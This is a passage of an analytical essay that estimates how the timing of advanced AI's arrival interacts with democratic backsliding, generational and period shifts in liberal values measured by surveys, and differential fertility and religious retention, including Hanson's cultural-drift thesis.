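The reversals in France in 1802 and the American South after 1877 were mainly seizures of power. Napoleon, who had taken power in a coup, sent troops to Guadeloupe to subdue people who did not want to be slaves again. Most white Southerners had never accepted black citizenship, so their beliefs hardly had to change. Armed groups and election fraud drove black voters from the polls as Northerners grew less willing to stop them. Hungarians elected Orbán, but they do not seem to have turned against democracy. In *Is democracy in danger?*, an earlier draft of his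 study of democratic breakdown, Treisman (2021) compared opinion surveys with V-Dem's ratings for 2000 to 2018. In Hungary, public support for democracy tended to be higher when the country's democracy was rated lower. He found no link between public support and backsliding in liberal democracies overall, but did find one in weaker democracies.

Democracies seem to end most often through seizures of power. Huntington found that, apart from cases of foreign intervention, people in power or close to it were nearly always responsible, and that voters or popular revolts ended democracy in one or two cases at most. A loss imposed by force can last a long time even when people still want what was taken. Black Southerners waited 88 years to regain what they had lost, because the people who had taken power kept it.

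### From counts to probabilities

The best counts come from a January 2025 policy brief by V-Dem. It records 99 episodes of backsliding that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 64 of them since 1994. Democracy broke down in about 80 per cent of the episodes. In 46 per cent of all episodes it broke down but later returned, and in most of these the decline stopped within about five years. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after declining for more than a decade. Hungary will be an exception if it recovers fully.

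Researchers disagree about how successful these recoveries are. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 93 per cent of turnarounds since 1900 restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy, but that figure includes countries that were never democratic. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examined only cases in which a democracy became authoritarian and then democratic again. Before 1994, 82 per cent of these recoveries lasted at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 per cent have not, and the only two that did, in Mali and Malawi, failed in the sixth year. The paper attributes these failures partly to officials the old regime appointed and partly to new leaders who like the powers they inherit.

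V-Dem's counts give a rough chance of reversal for an average democracy. The world had about 90 democracies at a time over those thirty years, so 64 episodes amount to 64 / (30 × 90), or about 2.4 per cent a year for each democracy. The chance that a democracy begins at least one reversal within t years is then 1 − 0.976^t, which is 52 per cent for thirty years. V-Dem reports that 46 per cent of democracies have backslid since 1994. The calculated figure is higher partly because some countries backslid more than once.

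For lock-in, however, it matters most whether a reversal is under way when advanced AI arrives. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which reversals begin and *b* the yearly rate at which they end. If both stay constant, the chance of being in a reversal after t years is

p + (P₀ − p) × e^(−(a + b)t), where p = a / (a + b).

P₀ is 1 for a country already in a reversal and 0 for any other. If reversals last ten years on average, a guess that allows for both quick recoveries and long dictatorships, then *a* is 0.024, *b* is 0.1, and p is 19 per cent.

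| Length of delay | At least one new reversal begins in a healthy democracy | In reversal when AI arrives, if healthy now | In reversal when AI arrives, if already in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 2% | 91% |
| 5 years | 11% | 9% | 63% |
| 10 years | 22% | 14% | 43% |
| 30 years | 52% | 19% | 21% |

For a healthy democracy, the risk rises with longer delays but levels off, because most early reversals end before AI arrives. For a country already declining, as the United States is, waiting reduces the risk. The last column is probably too optimistic about long delays. The formula makes recovery equally likely every year, but V-Dem's evidence suggests that recovery is most likely in the first few years and very unlikely after ten. A country that does not recover soon could remain in reversal for most of a thirty-year delay.

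### How far to trust the numbers

We can't calculate a rate from the six famous reversals, because the table leaves out the gains that lasted. Britain never restored slavery after 1833, and hardly any country that still holds free elections has taken the vote back from women. People also remember dramatic failures more easily than quiet successes. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman 2024) argues that heavy news coverage can distort people's sense of the risk to democracy in this way.

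If the present decline counts as a third reverse wave, the world has had three in about two hundred years, a rate of about 1.5 per cent a year. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance that another begins within thirty years runs from 9 to 73 per cent.

V-Dem's 64 episodes are a larger sample, but they are not independent. Huntington describes "reverse snowballing", in which the fall of one democracy encourages would-be dictators elsewhere. Conquest can connect cases even more directly. Treisman's list of democracies that ended through invasion includes seven in Europe that Germany ended between 1938 and 1940, and for forecasting these are closer to one event than seven. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ is only 0.1,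 the 64 episodes contain about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error of the yearly rate grows from 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

Dependence between countries also makes the worst outcomes more likely. Suppose that three democracies lead in AI and each has a 19 per cent chance of being in reversal when AI arrives. The chance that all three are in reversal together is less than 1 per cent if the risks are independent, but 19 per cent if the countries are always in reversal at the same time.

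The rates can also change. Treisman used income and state capacity, with data up to 1999, to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The model did well on three indices, but on V-Dem's measure it predicted 19 failures and there were 40. Other changes might mean that past rates overstate the risk today. *How Democracy Ends*, a review of David Runciman's book of the same name, argues that the failures of the 1930s depended on large populations of young men, and today's rich countries have much older populations.

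### If AI arrives in the middle

A temporary reversal could have permanent effects if advanced AI arrived before it ended. If Germany had developed advanced AI in 1928, an elected government would have controlled it, but in 1940 Hitler would have, and Nazi rule might have lasted indefinitely instead of twelve years. The chance of AI arriving during a reversal depends on the share of time a country spends in one, so one long dictatorship can be as dangerous as several short ones.

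However, the global number of democracies may matter little at that moment. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, only three years after the low point of the first reverse wave, when it was one of 12 democracies in the world by Huntington's count.

An election could also end a mild reversal after AI arrived, if the government still had to accept defeat. Orbán conceded three hours after the polls closed, according to Prospect's *The fight for Hungarian democracy is only just beginning* (2026). A ruler whose police and army ran on loyal AI would have less reason to concede.

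The danger may also continue after a reversal ends. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes Magyar's government as rebuilding democracy with energy and conviction, despite occasional stumbles. But *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* (Szijarto, 2026) asks whether Magyar can curb his own supermajority to restore the checks and balances that Orbán dismantled. A country that acquired advanced AI at that stage of its recovery might have a much better government than before, but still have little to restrain that government if it turned bad.

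## What surveys show about values across generations

Surveys are better evidence of what ordinary people believe than past reversals of liberal gains, because most of those reversals began with a seizure of power. Surveys also help forecast the public's values, since most of the people who will be adults in 2056 are already alive and many are old enough to survey. If the young are more liberal than the old and stay that way, the public should become more liberal during a long delay as the old die. But some political scientists claim that the young are turning against democracy, in which case the public should become less liberal.

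The widest evidence comes from the World Values Survey, a network of social scientists who have asked national samples many of the same questions since 1981 and have now covered almost 100 countries. *Work Motivation*, a study that uses the data, reports that in the seventh wave, which began in 2017, local organisations interviewed at least 1,000 people per country, mostly face to face.

### Growing up secure

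Ronald Inglehart, the survey's founding president, and the political scientist Christian Welzel developed the best-known theory of why values change. In their theory, people who grow up poor or in danger learn to value order, obedience and the protection of the group. People who grow up with enough to eat, long schooling and little fear of early death take survival for granted and want to decide things for themselves. Inglehart and Welzel think these values settle by early adulthood and mostly last for life, so a country that becomes secure liberalises over decades as younger generations replace older ones. The survey's organisers, quoted in Democracy Digest, credit this process with part of the wave of new democracies in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

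This differs from Benjamin Friedman's theory, in which tolerance depends on whether incomes are rising now. If Inglehart and Welzel are right, a recession during a five-year delay would have little effect on adults' values, and its effect on children would appear only later.

Welzel calls the values of people who grew up secure "emancipative". *Why the Future Is Democratic* (Welzel 2021) describes his index of these values, which combines twelve questions on four themes: equality between men and women, independence rather than obedience in children, free speech and a say in public affairs, and tolerance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Scores run from 0 to 1.

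### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that 25-year-olds are more liberal than 70-year-olds. This could be an effect of age, if people become more conservative as they get older, or of birth cohort, if people born around 2000 are more liberal at every age than people born around 1955. One survey cannot distinguish these explanations, because everyone who is 25 this year was born at about the same time. Repeated surveys can also reveal a period effect, which is a change in people of all ages at once, such as increased fear after a terrorist attack.

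Even many surveys do not fully solve the problem, because the year of the survey always equals a person's birth year plus their age. If each cohort were one point more liberal than the cohort born a year earlier, and nobody ever changed their mind, the data would look the same as if everyone became one point more liberal each calendar year but one point less liberal with each year of age. Researchers can choose between the two accounts only by making an extra assumption, such as that ageing has little effect after 30.

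The distinction affects how values would change during a delay. If the young are liberal only because they are young, the average will stay where it is, since they will age and other young people will replace them. A cohort effect moves the average slowly and fairly predictably, while a period effect can move it within months and then vanish.

Generational replacement changes public values slowly. Suppose that 1.5 per cent of adults die each year, the same number come of age, and the new adults are 20 percentage points more likely to hold some liberal view than those who died. Support for that view then rises by 0.015 × 20, or 0.3 points a year. That comes to 1.5 points over a five-year delay, 3 points over ten years and 9 over thirty, leaving aside migration and the different birth rates of liberal and conservative families. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points,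 so even ten years of replacement would be hard to detect. If public values change noticeably during a short or medium delay, almost all of the change will come from living adults changing their minds.

### Living people change their minds

Alexander and Welzel (2018), in *Online Exchange on “Democratic Deconsolidation”*, examined attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality in Argentina, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Average support for liberal views rose from 32 per cent in 1981–83 to 45 per cent in 1995–98 and 53 per cent in 2011–14. Support was 46 per cent among people born before 1930 and 61 per cent among those born after 1990.

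If 1.5 per cent of adults were replaced each year, a gap of 15 points between the oldest and youngest would have raised the average by about 7 points in thirty years. The actual rise was 21 points, so replacement explains only about a third of it. The figure for the oldest cohort points the same way. In the early 1980s people of all ages averaged 32 per cent, and those born before 1930 were presumably below the average. If they later reached 46 per cent, many must have become more liberal after the age of fifty. (Some of the increase may have a duller cause, since educated people tend to be more liberal and live longer.)

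This is evidence against the claim that values settle in youth, at least for values about sex and marriage. It also weakens a method Welzel uses to reconstruct the past, which treats the values that people born in a given year report in a recent survey as evidence of what they valued when they were young. In these seven countries, the method would make the 1980s look more liberal than they were.

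Because adults can change their views, liberalisation can happen much faster than generational replacement allows, so a medium delay might bring real improvement. But adults who adopted a view at fifty can presumably drop it at seventy, so the gains would be less secure than the theory of generational replacement suggests.

### Rising values, widening gaps

Welzel expects liberalisation to continue. He finds emancipative values rising in most places with survey data, and argues that trouble follows when a government is much more or less democratic than its people's values would suggest. In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina, Chile, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and South Africa were much less democratic than their people's values would suggest, and all later became democracies. Hungary, Poland and Romania had the opposite mismatch, because the European Union required more democracy of them than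 their populations demanded, and populists exploited the gap. On this view, China's rulers can slow the effect of rising education and living standards by promoting nationalism, but cannot stop it.

Welzel also argued that democracies backslide only where emancipative values are weak. The steep decline of democracy in the United States in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless emancipative values are substantially weaker there than in other rich Western countries. Hungary and Poland have meanwhile voted out the governments he used as examples. The theory may still be right about the long run, since he allows for illiberal cycles that interrupt the trend, but a ten-year cycle could last through an entire medium delay.

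Jackson and Medvedev (2024) present a larger challenge in *Worldwide divergence of values*. They analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated each country's average answer and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and obedience, and it more than doubled for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable.

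Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest. When researchers first surveyed Australia, 39 per cent of people named obedience as an important quality in children, compared with 32 per cent in Pakistan's first survey. By the latest surveys, Australia's figure had fallen to 18 per cent and Pakistan's had risen to 49 per cent. Such opposite movements explain only part of the divergence. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap grew by half even though both places became more tolerant. Their average incomes followed almost the same path, so wealth alone does not explain the difference.

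Jackson and Medvedev found that across Asia and Africa as a whole, support for the emancipative side of the seven most divergent values had stayed about the same. But Welzel reports that emancipative values are rising through generational replacement in every part of the world. Some of the disagreement may come from Welzel's method of projecting backwards. If young Indians or Nigerians are more liberal than old ones, this method will show a rise even if the national average has not moved. The repeated surveys are more direct evidence, though they cover fewer countries in the early years.

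The divergence has slowed. In the 33 countries with surveys in each of the study's last three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move further apart in the 2010s. So there is little basis for projecting that the gap would keep widening over thirty years. But prevailing values still differ more between countries than they did in 1981, so a delay that changed which country led in AI would matter more now than it would have then.

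### Are the young turning against democracy?

Foa and Mounk (2016), in *The Democratic Disconnect*, argued that younger people in North America and Western Europe were losing their attachment to democracy. Their most famous figures come from a survey question on how essential it is to live in a democracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among Americans born before the Second World War, 72 per cent chose 10, compared with about 30 per cent of those born since 1980. The share of Americans who thought it would be good for the army to rule had risen from one in sixteen in 1995 to one in six.

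The headline figures count only answers of 10, so a person who chose 9 counts the same as one who chose 1. Other evidence in the article doesn't have this problem. In 1995, 16 per cent of Americans in their late teens or early twenties called democracy a bad system for their country, and in 2011, 24 per cent of people that age did. Both groups were young when they answered, so youth cannot explain the difference. A period effect, meaning a change in opinion across all ages, might explain some of it, because the share among those who were young in 1995 later rose from 16 to 20 per cent.

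Alexander and Welzel replied that the decline was tiny. In their seven countries, support for democracy fell from 81 per cent in 1995–98 to 77 per cent in 2011–14. Support was 79 per cent in the oldest cohort and 74 per cent in the youngest, and birth cohort accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. The Monkey Cage's *No, people really aren’t turning away from democracy* (2016) also reported small effects across Western countries. The largest was that people born in the 1990s were about three points more favourable to a strong leader than people born in the 1960s.

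The effect that replacement would have depends heavily on the measure. The table applies the same replacement rate of 1.5 per cent a year to three of these gaps between the oldest and youngest, assuming that each is a lasting difference between cohorts.

| Length of delay | Liberal views on sex and marriage, seven countries (gap of +15) | Support for democracy, seven countries (gap of −5) | Top rating for living in a democracy, United States (gap of −42) |
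|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +0.2 points | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 5 years | +1.1 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| 10 years | +2.3 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| 30 years | +6.8 | −2.3 | −18.9 |

These are probably overestimates, since few people born before the war are still alive, and the generations that will die in the next thirty years differ less from the young. Even without correcting for this, only the American figure would be large, and only if the delay were long.

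Alexander and Welzel also argue, more ambitiously, that support for democracy has changed its meaning. In the oldest cohort, 36 per cent of people supported democracy and held illiberal views on sex and marriage, while 25 per cent supported it and held liberal views. In the youngest cohort, the figures were 15 and 45 per cent. Across 90 countries, the share of liberal supporters explained more than half of the variation in how democratic a country was. But this correlation is between countries, so it doesn't rule out that a person could accept divorce and still want the government to silence its critics.

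*Searching for the Democratic Disconnect* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Alexander Wuttke and colleagues, who tried to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Wuttke's team used surveys from 18 European democracies and published their analysis plan before they had the data, so that they could not pick the results they liked. Support for democracy was stable or rising, with only modest differences between generations. But in some countries the young were more open to undemocratic alternatives than the generation that came of age in the 1960s and 1970s. In Norway and Sweden the oldest people were also more open to a strong leader, so replacing them with equally receptive young people would leave average openness there almost unchanged.

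Foa and Mounk later moderated their claim. *Democratic Deconsolidation in Developed Democracies, 1995–2018*, which uses surveys from 2017, describes a "mild form" of the change in a significant number of rich democracies. Welzel, in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, still denies any general erosion over time or between generations.

The United States may be an exception. Claassen and Magalhães, in *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally*, analysed 12 national surveys from 1995 to 2019 and attributed young Americans' lower support for democracy largely to a long generational decline. Levine, in *Americans’ pride in democracy, by generation*, finds that today's age differences in pride are fairly typical and that people change over their lives. But pride differs from support, because someone can be ashamed of how American democracy works and still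 want no other system. The evidence of a generational decline is strongest in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, which makes it more worrying than a similar finding elsewhere would be.

### The newest surveys

The most recent European evidence comes from De Simone and colleagues, who combined about 55,000 interviews from Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom between 1996 and 2022. On average 92 per cent of people approved of having a democratic system, with no clear downward trend. But more than 20 per cent approved of a strong leader who does not bother with parliament and elections, so at least 12 per cent approved of both. People under 35 were less likely than older people to approve of such a leader in Belgium and France, but more likely to in the United Kingdom, by about 11 points in 2022.

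Nearly everyone likes the word "democracy", so De Simone and colleagues also used a survey from January 2025 in which people said whether they would accept particular restrictions, such as limits on the media, the courts or party competition. It had about 15,000 usable responses. Under-35s defended liberal principles less firmly than older people in six of the eight countries. A single survey cannot show whether they will defend them more firmly as they age. The respondents also chose to join the online panel, which makes the sample less reliable than a random one.

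Education made a larger difference than age. Kotschy and Sunde, in *Does Demography Determine Democratic Attitudes?*, similarly find that support for democracy differs about ten times as much by education and income as by age and cohort. If schooling itself makes people more supportive of democracy, its spread could outweigh any generational decline. De Simone and colleagues suspect instead that graduates defend a system that gives them high status. In that case, more degrees would do little to raise average support, because status is relative.

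Several polls from 2025 and 2026 covered only young people. Polskie Radio's *Young Europeans’ faith in democracy falters, poll shows* (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 6,768 people aged 16 to 26 in seven European countries, in which 57 per cent said democracy was the best system. The share ranged from 48 per cent in Poland to 71 per cent in Germany. In the United States, CIRCLE (2025), a research centre at Tufts University, grouped people aged 18 to 29 by their attitudes to democracy. iKNOW Politics' *Most young people support democracy* reports that 62 per cent valued it but did little more than vote, while 31 per cent were sceptical and more inclined to accept authoritarian rule. Financial Nigeria's *Africa’s Gen Z backs democracy but rejects Western models, survey shows* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of 4,901 Africans aged 18 to 24 in 16 countries said democracy was always preferable.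 Without older people's answers to the same questions, these results are not evidence of a change between generations.

### Young men and young women

A generation can also be divided in ways its average doesn't show. De Simone and colleagues cite research showing that young women have become markedly more liberal over the past decade, while young men have stayed about the same or become more conservative. Across 30 European countries, populist radical right parties have nearly two male voters for each female one. PULSE-Z's *Democracy under pressure* reports a similar divide in the 2025 YouGov poll. Young women in Germany, France and Italy tended to choose progressive positions, while young men in Poland and Greece were increasingly leaning towards conservative ones. The share of all respondents who called themselves right-wing had risen from 14 per cent in 2021 to 19 per cent.

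Progressive opinions do not guarantee support for limits on power. In the January 2025 survey, women were, if anything, less committed than men to the liberal principles it tested. De Simone and colleagues suggest that some women may see courts and other institutions as biased against them, but did not test this.

The split between young men and women doesn't necessarily affect the average. If young women are 35 points more liberal than the people who die and young men only 5 points more, generational replacement still makes the public 0.3 points more liberal each year. The split could matter more among the people who control AI. Most executives and military commanders are men, and if that remains true in thirty years, the views of today's young men will be a better guide to those leaders' views than the average for the whole generation.

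### Concern for foreigners

The four themes in Welzel's index do not concern foreigners, nor do the seven questions on which countries diverged most. Much of the best evidence of liberalisation is therefore about how people treat fellow citizens, and a forecast of cosmopolitan values needs separate evidence.

There are reasons to expect attitudes toward immigrants to change differently from attitudes toward homosexuality and divorce. Many people became more tolerant of homosexuality after a friend or relative came out, but people rarely discover that someone they are already close to is an immigrant. People also lose nothing by accepting a neighbour's divorce, whereas they often believe, rightly or wrongly, that immigrants compete with them for housing and work.

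Opinion on immigration can also swing very quickly. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 41 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2024, then fell to 30 per cent in 2025. At 0.3 points a year, generational replacement would take more than eighty years to produce that 25-point fall. If advanced AI had arrived in 2024, the public would have been much less welcoming to immigrants than it was a year later, so for this attitude even a short delay could matter, in either direction.

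Young people seem comparatively open to world government. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, found that people aged 18 to 35 were among the age groups most in favour of one. It also notes that young voters helped far-right parties make large gains in Germany and France. The young people who favour a world parliament may not be the ones who vote for the far right, or the same people may dislike immigration and still want countries to cooperate on the climate.

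### Surveys under dictatorships

Surveys in autocracies are most useful on subjects the government does not care about. A Chinese or Iranian respondent has little reason to lie about whether children should be obedient or whether divorce is acceptable, and repeated surveys can show whether such views are changing. Jackson and Medvedev count China among the countries whose citizens increasingly agree with one another, but on values unlike the West's. This is some evidence against expecting Chinese values to become Western as the country grows richer.

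Answers to questions about politics are much harder to interpret. People may praise their rulers out of fear, and those in prison or exile are missing from the sample. Respondents may also understand words like "democracy" differently than researchers do. Welzel reports that more than half of the people surveyed worldwide accept "people obey their rulers" as a description of democracy. Chinese leaders call their own system a democracy, so a Chinese citizen who says she supports democracy may be endorsing one-party rule.

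Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the effect of fear on people's answers. They show half of the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has revealed an opinion. But the method cannot correct for propaganda that people sincerely believe, or show what they would think after a few years of a free press.

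## Birth rates, religion and cultural drift

A country's values can change even if nobody changes their mind, because some people have more children than others and children often grow up to share their parents' views. In most rich countries, religious conservatives have larger families than secular liberals. Some writers conclude that after a long delay, advanced AI would arrive in a more traditional world. That would happen only if the difference in birth rates persists and most of the children keep their parents' values.

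### Large families in the United States

Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, measured the effect using surveys of about 12,000 American adults between 2004 and 2018. Each additional sibling was associated with a rise of 2.6 percentage points in opposition to abortion and 2.2 points in opposition to same-sex marriage.

Suppose one couple has a single child, who accepts same-sex marriage, and another couple has three, who all oppose it. Half the families produced opponents, but three quarters of the children are opponents. Vogl and Freese removed this effect by dividing each person's statistical weight by the number of children in the family they grew up in, so that every family counted once. With this weighting, opposition to abortion was 53 per cent instead of 57, and opposition to same-sex marriage was 38 per cent instead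 of 41.

A generation of differences in family size added three or four points. Over the 14 years of the study, opposition to same-sex marriage fell by 33 points, from 58 to 25 per cent, mostly because attitudes changed in families of every size. Large families slowed the fall slightly, and by 2018 they accounted for 7.9 million of the 54.8 million remaining opponents. The effect matters more for abortion, where opinion hardly changed and a few points could decide a close vote.

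The effect is also narrow. Across 63 survey questions, Vogl and Freese found that family size was most strongly linked to views on sex, marriage and gender roles. Links to views on immigration, guns and public spending were weaker, and some ran in the opposite direction. Republicans did not have more children than other people. Religion and education explained most of the pattern. Fieder and Huber, in *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, also studied political leanings and attitudes to the family, using one survey of 15 European countries and another of 12. None of this shows that large families weaken support for elections or free speech.

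### Keeping the children

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicts that secularisation in the West will stall and then reverse around the middle of this century. Secular people have too few children to replace themselves, so they depend on recruits from moderate religion. Kaufmann thinks those recruits will run out, because moderate believers also have fairly small families and many of their children become secular. Strict groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredi Jews have large families and live apart, which helps keep their children in the faith.

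Everything depends on retention, the share of a group's children who stay in it. Suppose a strict group makes up 20 per cent of a population and its women have 3.0 children each, while everyone else has 1.6. Let *r* be retention, and assume that those who leave join the majority and nobody joins the group. Its share of the next generation is

(0.2 × 3.0 × r) / (0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.6) = 0.6r / 1.88.

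If 85 per cent of the children stay, the group's share rises to 27 per cent. If 60 per cent stay, it falls to 19 per cent, even though the group has nearly twice as many children per woman as the rest of the population. The share stays the same at a retention rate of about 63 per cent, which is the population's average fertility divided by the group's (1.88 / 3.0). The table continues the calculation, assuming that birth rates and retention never change and that those who leave have 1.6 children, like others outside the group.

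| Children who stay | Share after one generation | After two generations | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 47% | 100% |
| 85% | 27% | 35% | 68% |
| 60% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| 50% | 16% | 13% | 0% |

Even a group that loses only 15 per cent of its children never takes over completely, because its losses grow as the group grows, until they cancel its advantage in births.

These changes are slow. If young people again replace 1.5 per cent of adults each year, and 27 per cent of those young people belong to the group, its share of the adult population grows by about 0.1 percentage points during a one-year delay, 0.5 points in five years and 3 points in thirty. This assumes that the difference in births began a generation ago. A difference that began today would not affect the adult population for eighteen years.

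According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Amish grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, with more than six children per family and despite a substantial rate of defection. Their population doubled about every 16 years. But in 2013 they were less than 0.1 per cent of Americans, and another thirty years of growth at the same pace would leave them well below 1 per cent. Kaufmann's argument is more pressing in Israel, where about one person in seven is already Haredi.

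### Births against defections

The best figures on retention come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its report *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* covers surveys in 36 countries. At least 95 per cent of adults in India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand still belong to their childhood religion, but 28 per cent of adults in the United States, 36 per cent in the Netherlands and 50 per cent in South Korea do not. Pew counts only moves between major religions or out of religion altogether. Someone who leaves a Haredi community but still identifies as Jewish counts as having stayed, so Israel's high figure is little help in testing Kaufmann's claim about strict groups.

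Between 2010 and 2020, the share of the world's population with no religion rose from 23.3 to 24.2 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*. People with no religion were older than believers and had fewer children, but enough people left religion to outweigh this. Among adults under 55, 3.2 had left religion for every one who had joined after growing up without it.

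Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* (2026) projects that the religiously unaffiliated share of the world's population will fall from 24 per cent in 2020 to 17 per cent in 2070, as births among religious people outweigh losses from people leaving religion. The Muslim share would rise from 26 to 36 per cent, with Muslims outnumbering Christians by 2035, and the Christian share would stay at about 29 per cent. Muslim women had an average of 3.1 children in the early 2020s, compared with 2.0 for other women.

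The decline of the unaffiliated comes from China's shrinking population, not from people in most countries becoming more religious. Two thirds of the world's unaffiliated people lived in China in 2020. Pew expects China to have over 360 million fewer of them by 2070, and the rest of the world to have about 180 million more. In the United States, the unaffiliated share is projected to rise from 30 to 41 per cent, and Christians are projected to become a minority.

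The projection also assumes that people will keep changing religion at recent rates. Pew made the same assumption in 2015 and underestimated how many Americans and Britons would leave Christianity, as its demographer Conrad Hackett explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026). The assumption could now lead to an overestimate instead, since the decline of American Christianity may have levelled off after 2020.

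Fertility is easier to project, but it changes too. Pew expects Muslim fertility to fall to 2.2 children per woman by the late 2060s, according to Business Today's *Islam to be world's largest religion by 2035, Christianity surges in Africa*. In Europe it is already 1.9, below replacement level, as Hackett told The Christian Century in *Muslims projected to become world's largest faith group by 2035, Pew says*. Much of the present fertility gap therefore seems to reflect where Muslims live, and it should narrow as poor countries develop.

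Religious labels are only a rough guide to values. A Christian in Sweden may have little in common politically with a Christian in Uganda. A more religious world would also not necessarily be worse if it left dissenters alone.

### A world average and the people in charge

Population growth can slow the spread of liberal values among the world's adults even while most countries liberalise. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, combined surveys from 78 countries that are home to 86 per cent of the world's adults. Respondents said whether they thought men have more right to a job than women, university matters more for boys, and men make better political leaders. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more support for equality, the average country's score rose from 52.1 in 1995 to 62.5 in 2022, while the average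 adult's score rose only from 52.7 to 55.2.

Part of the reason is that the populations of the least egalitarian countries grew fastest. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0. Uneven population growth therefore lowered the average by about 1.8 points, less than a quarter of the difference between the two trends. The rest arose because support for equality rose less, or fell, in populous countries. Support declined in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and the North African and Islamic countries, each taken as a group, and differences in birth rates between countries cannot explain a decline within a country.

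Differences within countries work in the same direction. In the average country, women with less egalitarian views had 0.17 more children than other women. They also had children earlier, reaching an average of half a child each about a year and a half before other women did, so their children become adults sooner. Akaliyski and colleagues did not observe parents passing on these views, though other studies have found that children's attitudes to gender tend to resemble their parents'. Education accounts for part of the difference, and its spread could reduce both the gap in births and the inegalitarian views.

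Pew expects sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's population to keep rising, from 14 per cent in 2020 to 27 per cent in 2070, while Europe's falls from 10 to 6 per cent. Companies and governments in a few countries now control the leading AI systems, so this shift matters much less than it would if everyone in the world had an equal vote on what advanced AI should do. Africa's population could double without giving Africans any say over a company in California, and a smaller Chinese population will not weaken the Chinese government's control over Chinese AI.

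Migration could change the electorate or workforce of a country that leads in AI. But about 96 per cent of people live in the country where they were born, and Pew Research Center expects births and deaths to change the religious make-up of most large countries more than migration does.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Robin Hanson sees low birth rates as a symptom of a larger problem, cultural drift. He set out his theory in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay for the magazine Quillette, and discussed the essay on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). In a 2024 talk on the theory, outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he called drift "a really big fundamental problem".

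Hanson thinks competition between species matters more than competition within them, and he believes the same is true of cultures. A farmer can copy a neighbour's better plough, so good ploughs spread within a society. But when the whole society shares a norm, no neighbour has a better one to copy. If everyone expects people to study and build careers until they are thirty, a couple who have children at twenty are at a serious disadvantage, even if earlier parenthood would suit the society better. In the past, societies with harmful norms lost wars, starved or copied more successful neighbours. Over the last few centuries, many small cultures have merged into a few large and similar ones, and wealth and peace have let almost all of them survive, so little now removes harmful changes in norms as they arise.

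In a simple model of cultural drift, random changes push a society's norms away from what would help it survive, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the accumulated distance each generation. When *s* is small, the typical distance settles at a level proportional to 1/√s, so if selection becomes ten times weaker, norms end up about three times as far from what would help the society survive. The model assumes that changes are random, so the distance would be smaller if people tend to notice and correct harmful norms.

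Hanson's main evidence is low fertility. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 1.6 each generation is 24 per cent smaller than the one before. By evolutionary standards, rich, healthy people choosing not to replace themselves is a clear failure. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* adds rising mental illness, addiction and loneliness as possible further signs. It also summarises Hanson's forecast that population will fall, innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of groups like the Amish and the Haredim will take centuries to build a new civilisation.

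In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson explains why those groups would have to be insular as well as fertile. Some subcultures have many children while staying in close contact with the wider culture, but a large fraction of their young people leave, so he doubts they can keep growing. This is the same condition as in the worked example, applied over centuries. Hanson considers the outcome better than human extinction, and has looked for possible ways to preserve modern values through it, such as founding new subcultures that keep most of modern culture but are fertile and insular enough to last.

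### Is low fertility drift?

Fertility may be falling for reasons that have little to do with weak selection. It has dropped in societies as different as Italy, Iran and South Korea, which suggests a shared cause such as contraception, schooling or the cost of raising children. Hanson could answer that these countries now share much of one global culture. *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* disputes his forecast and attributes insular groups' high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is the explanation, many of their daughters may leave once they have an alternative.

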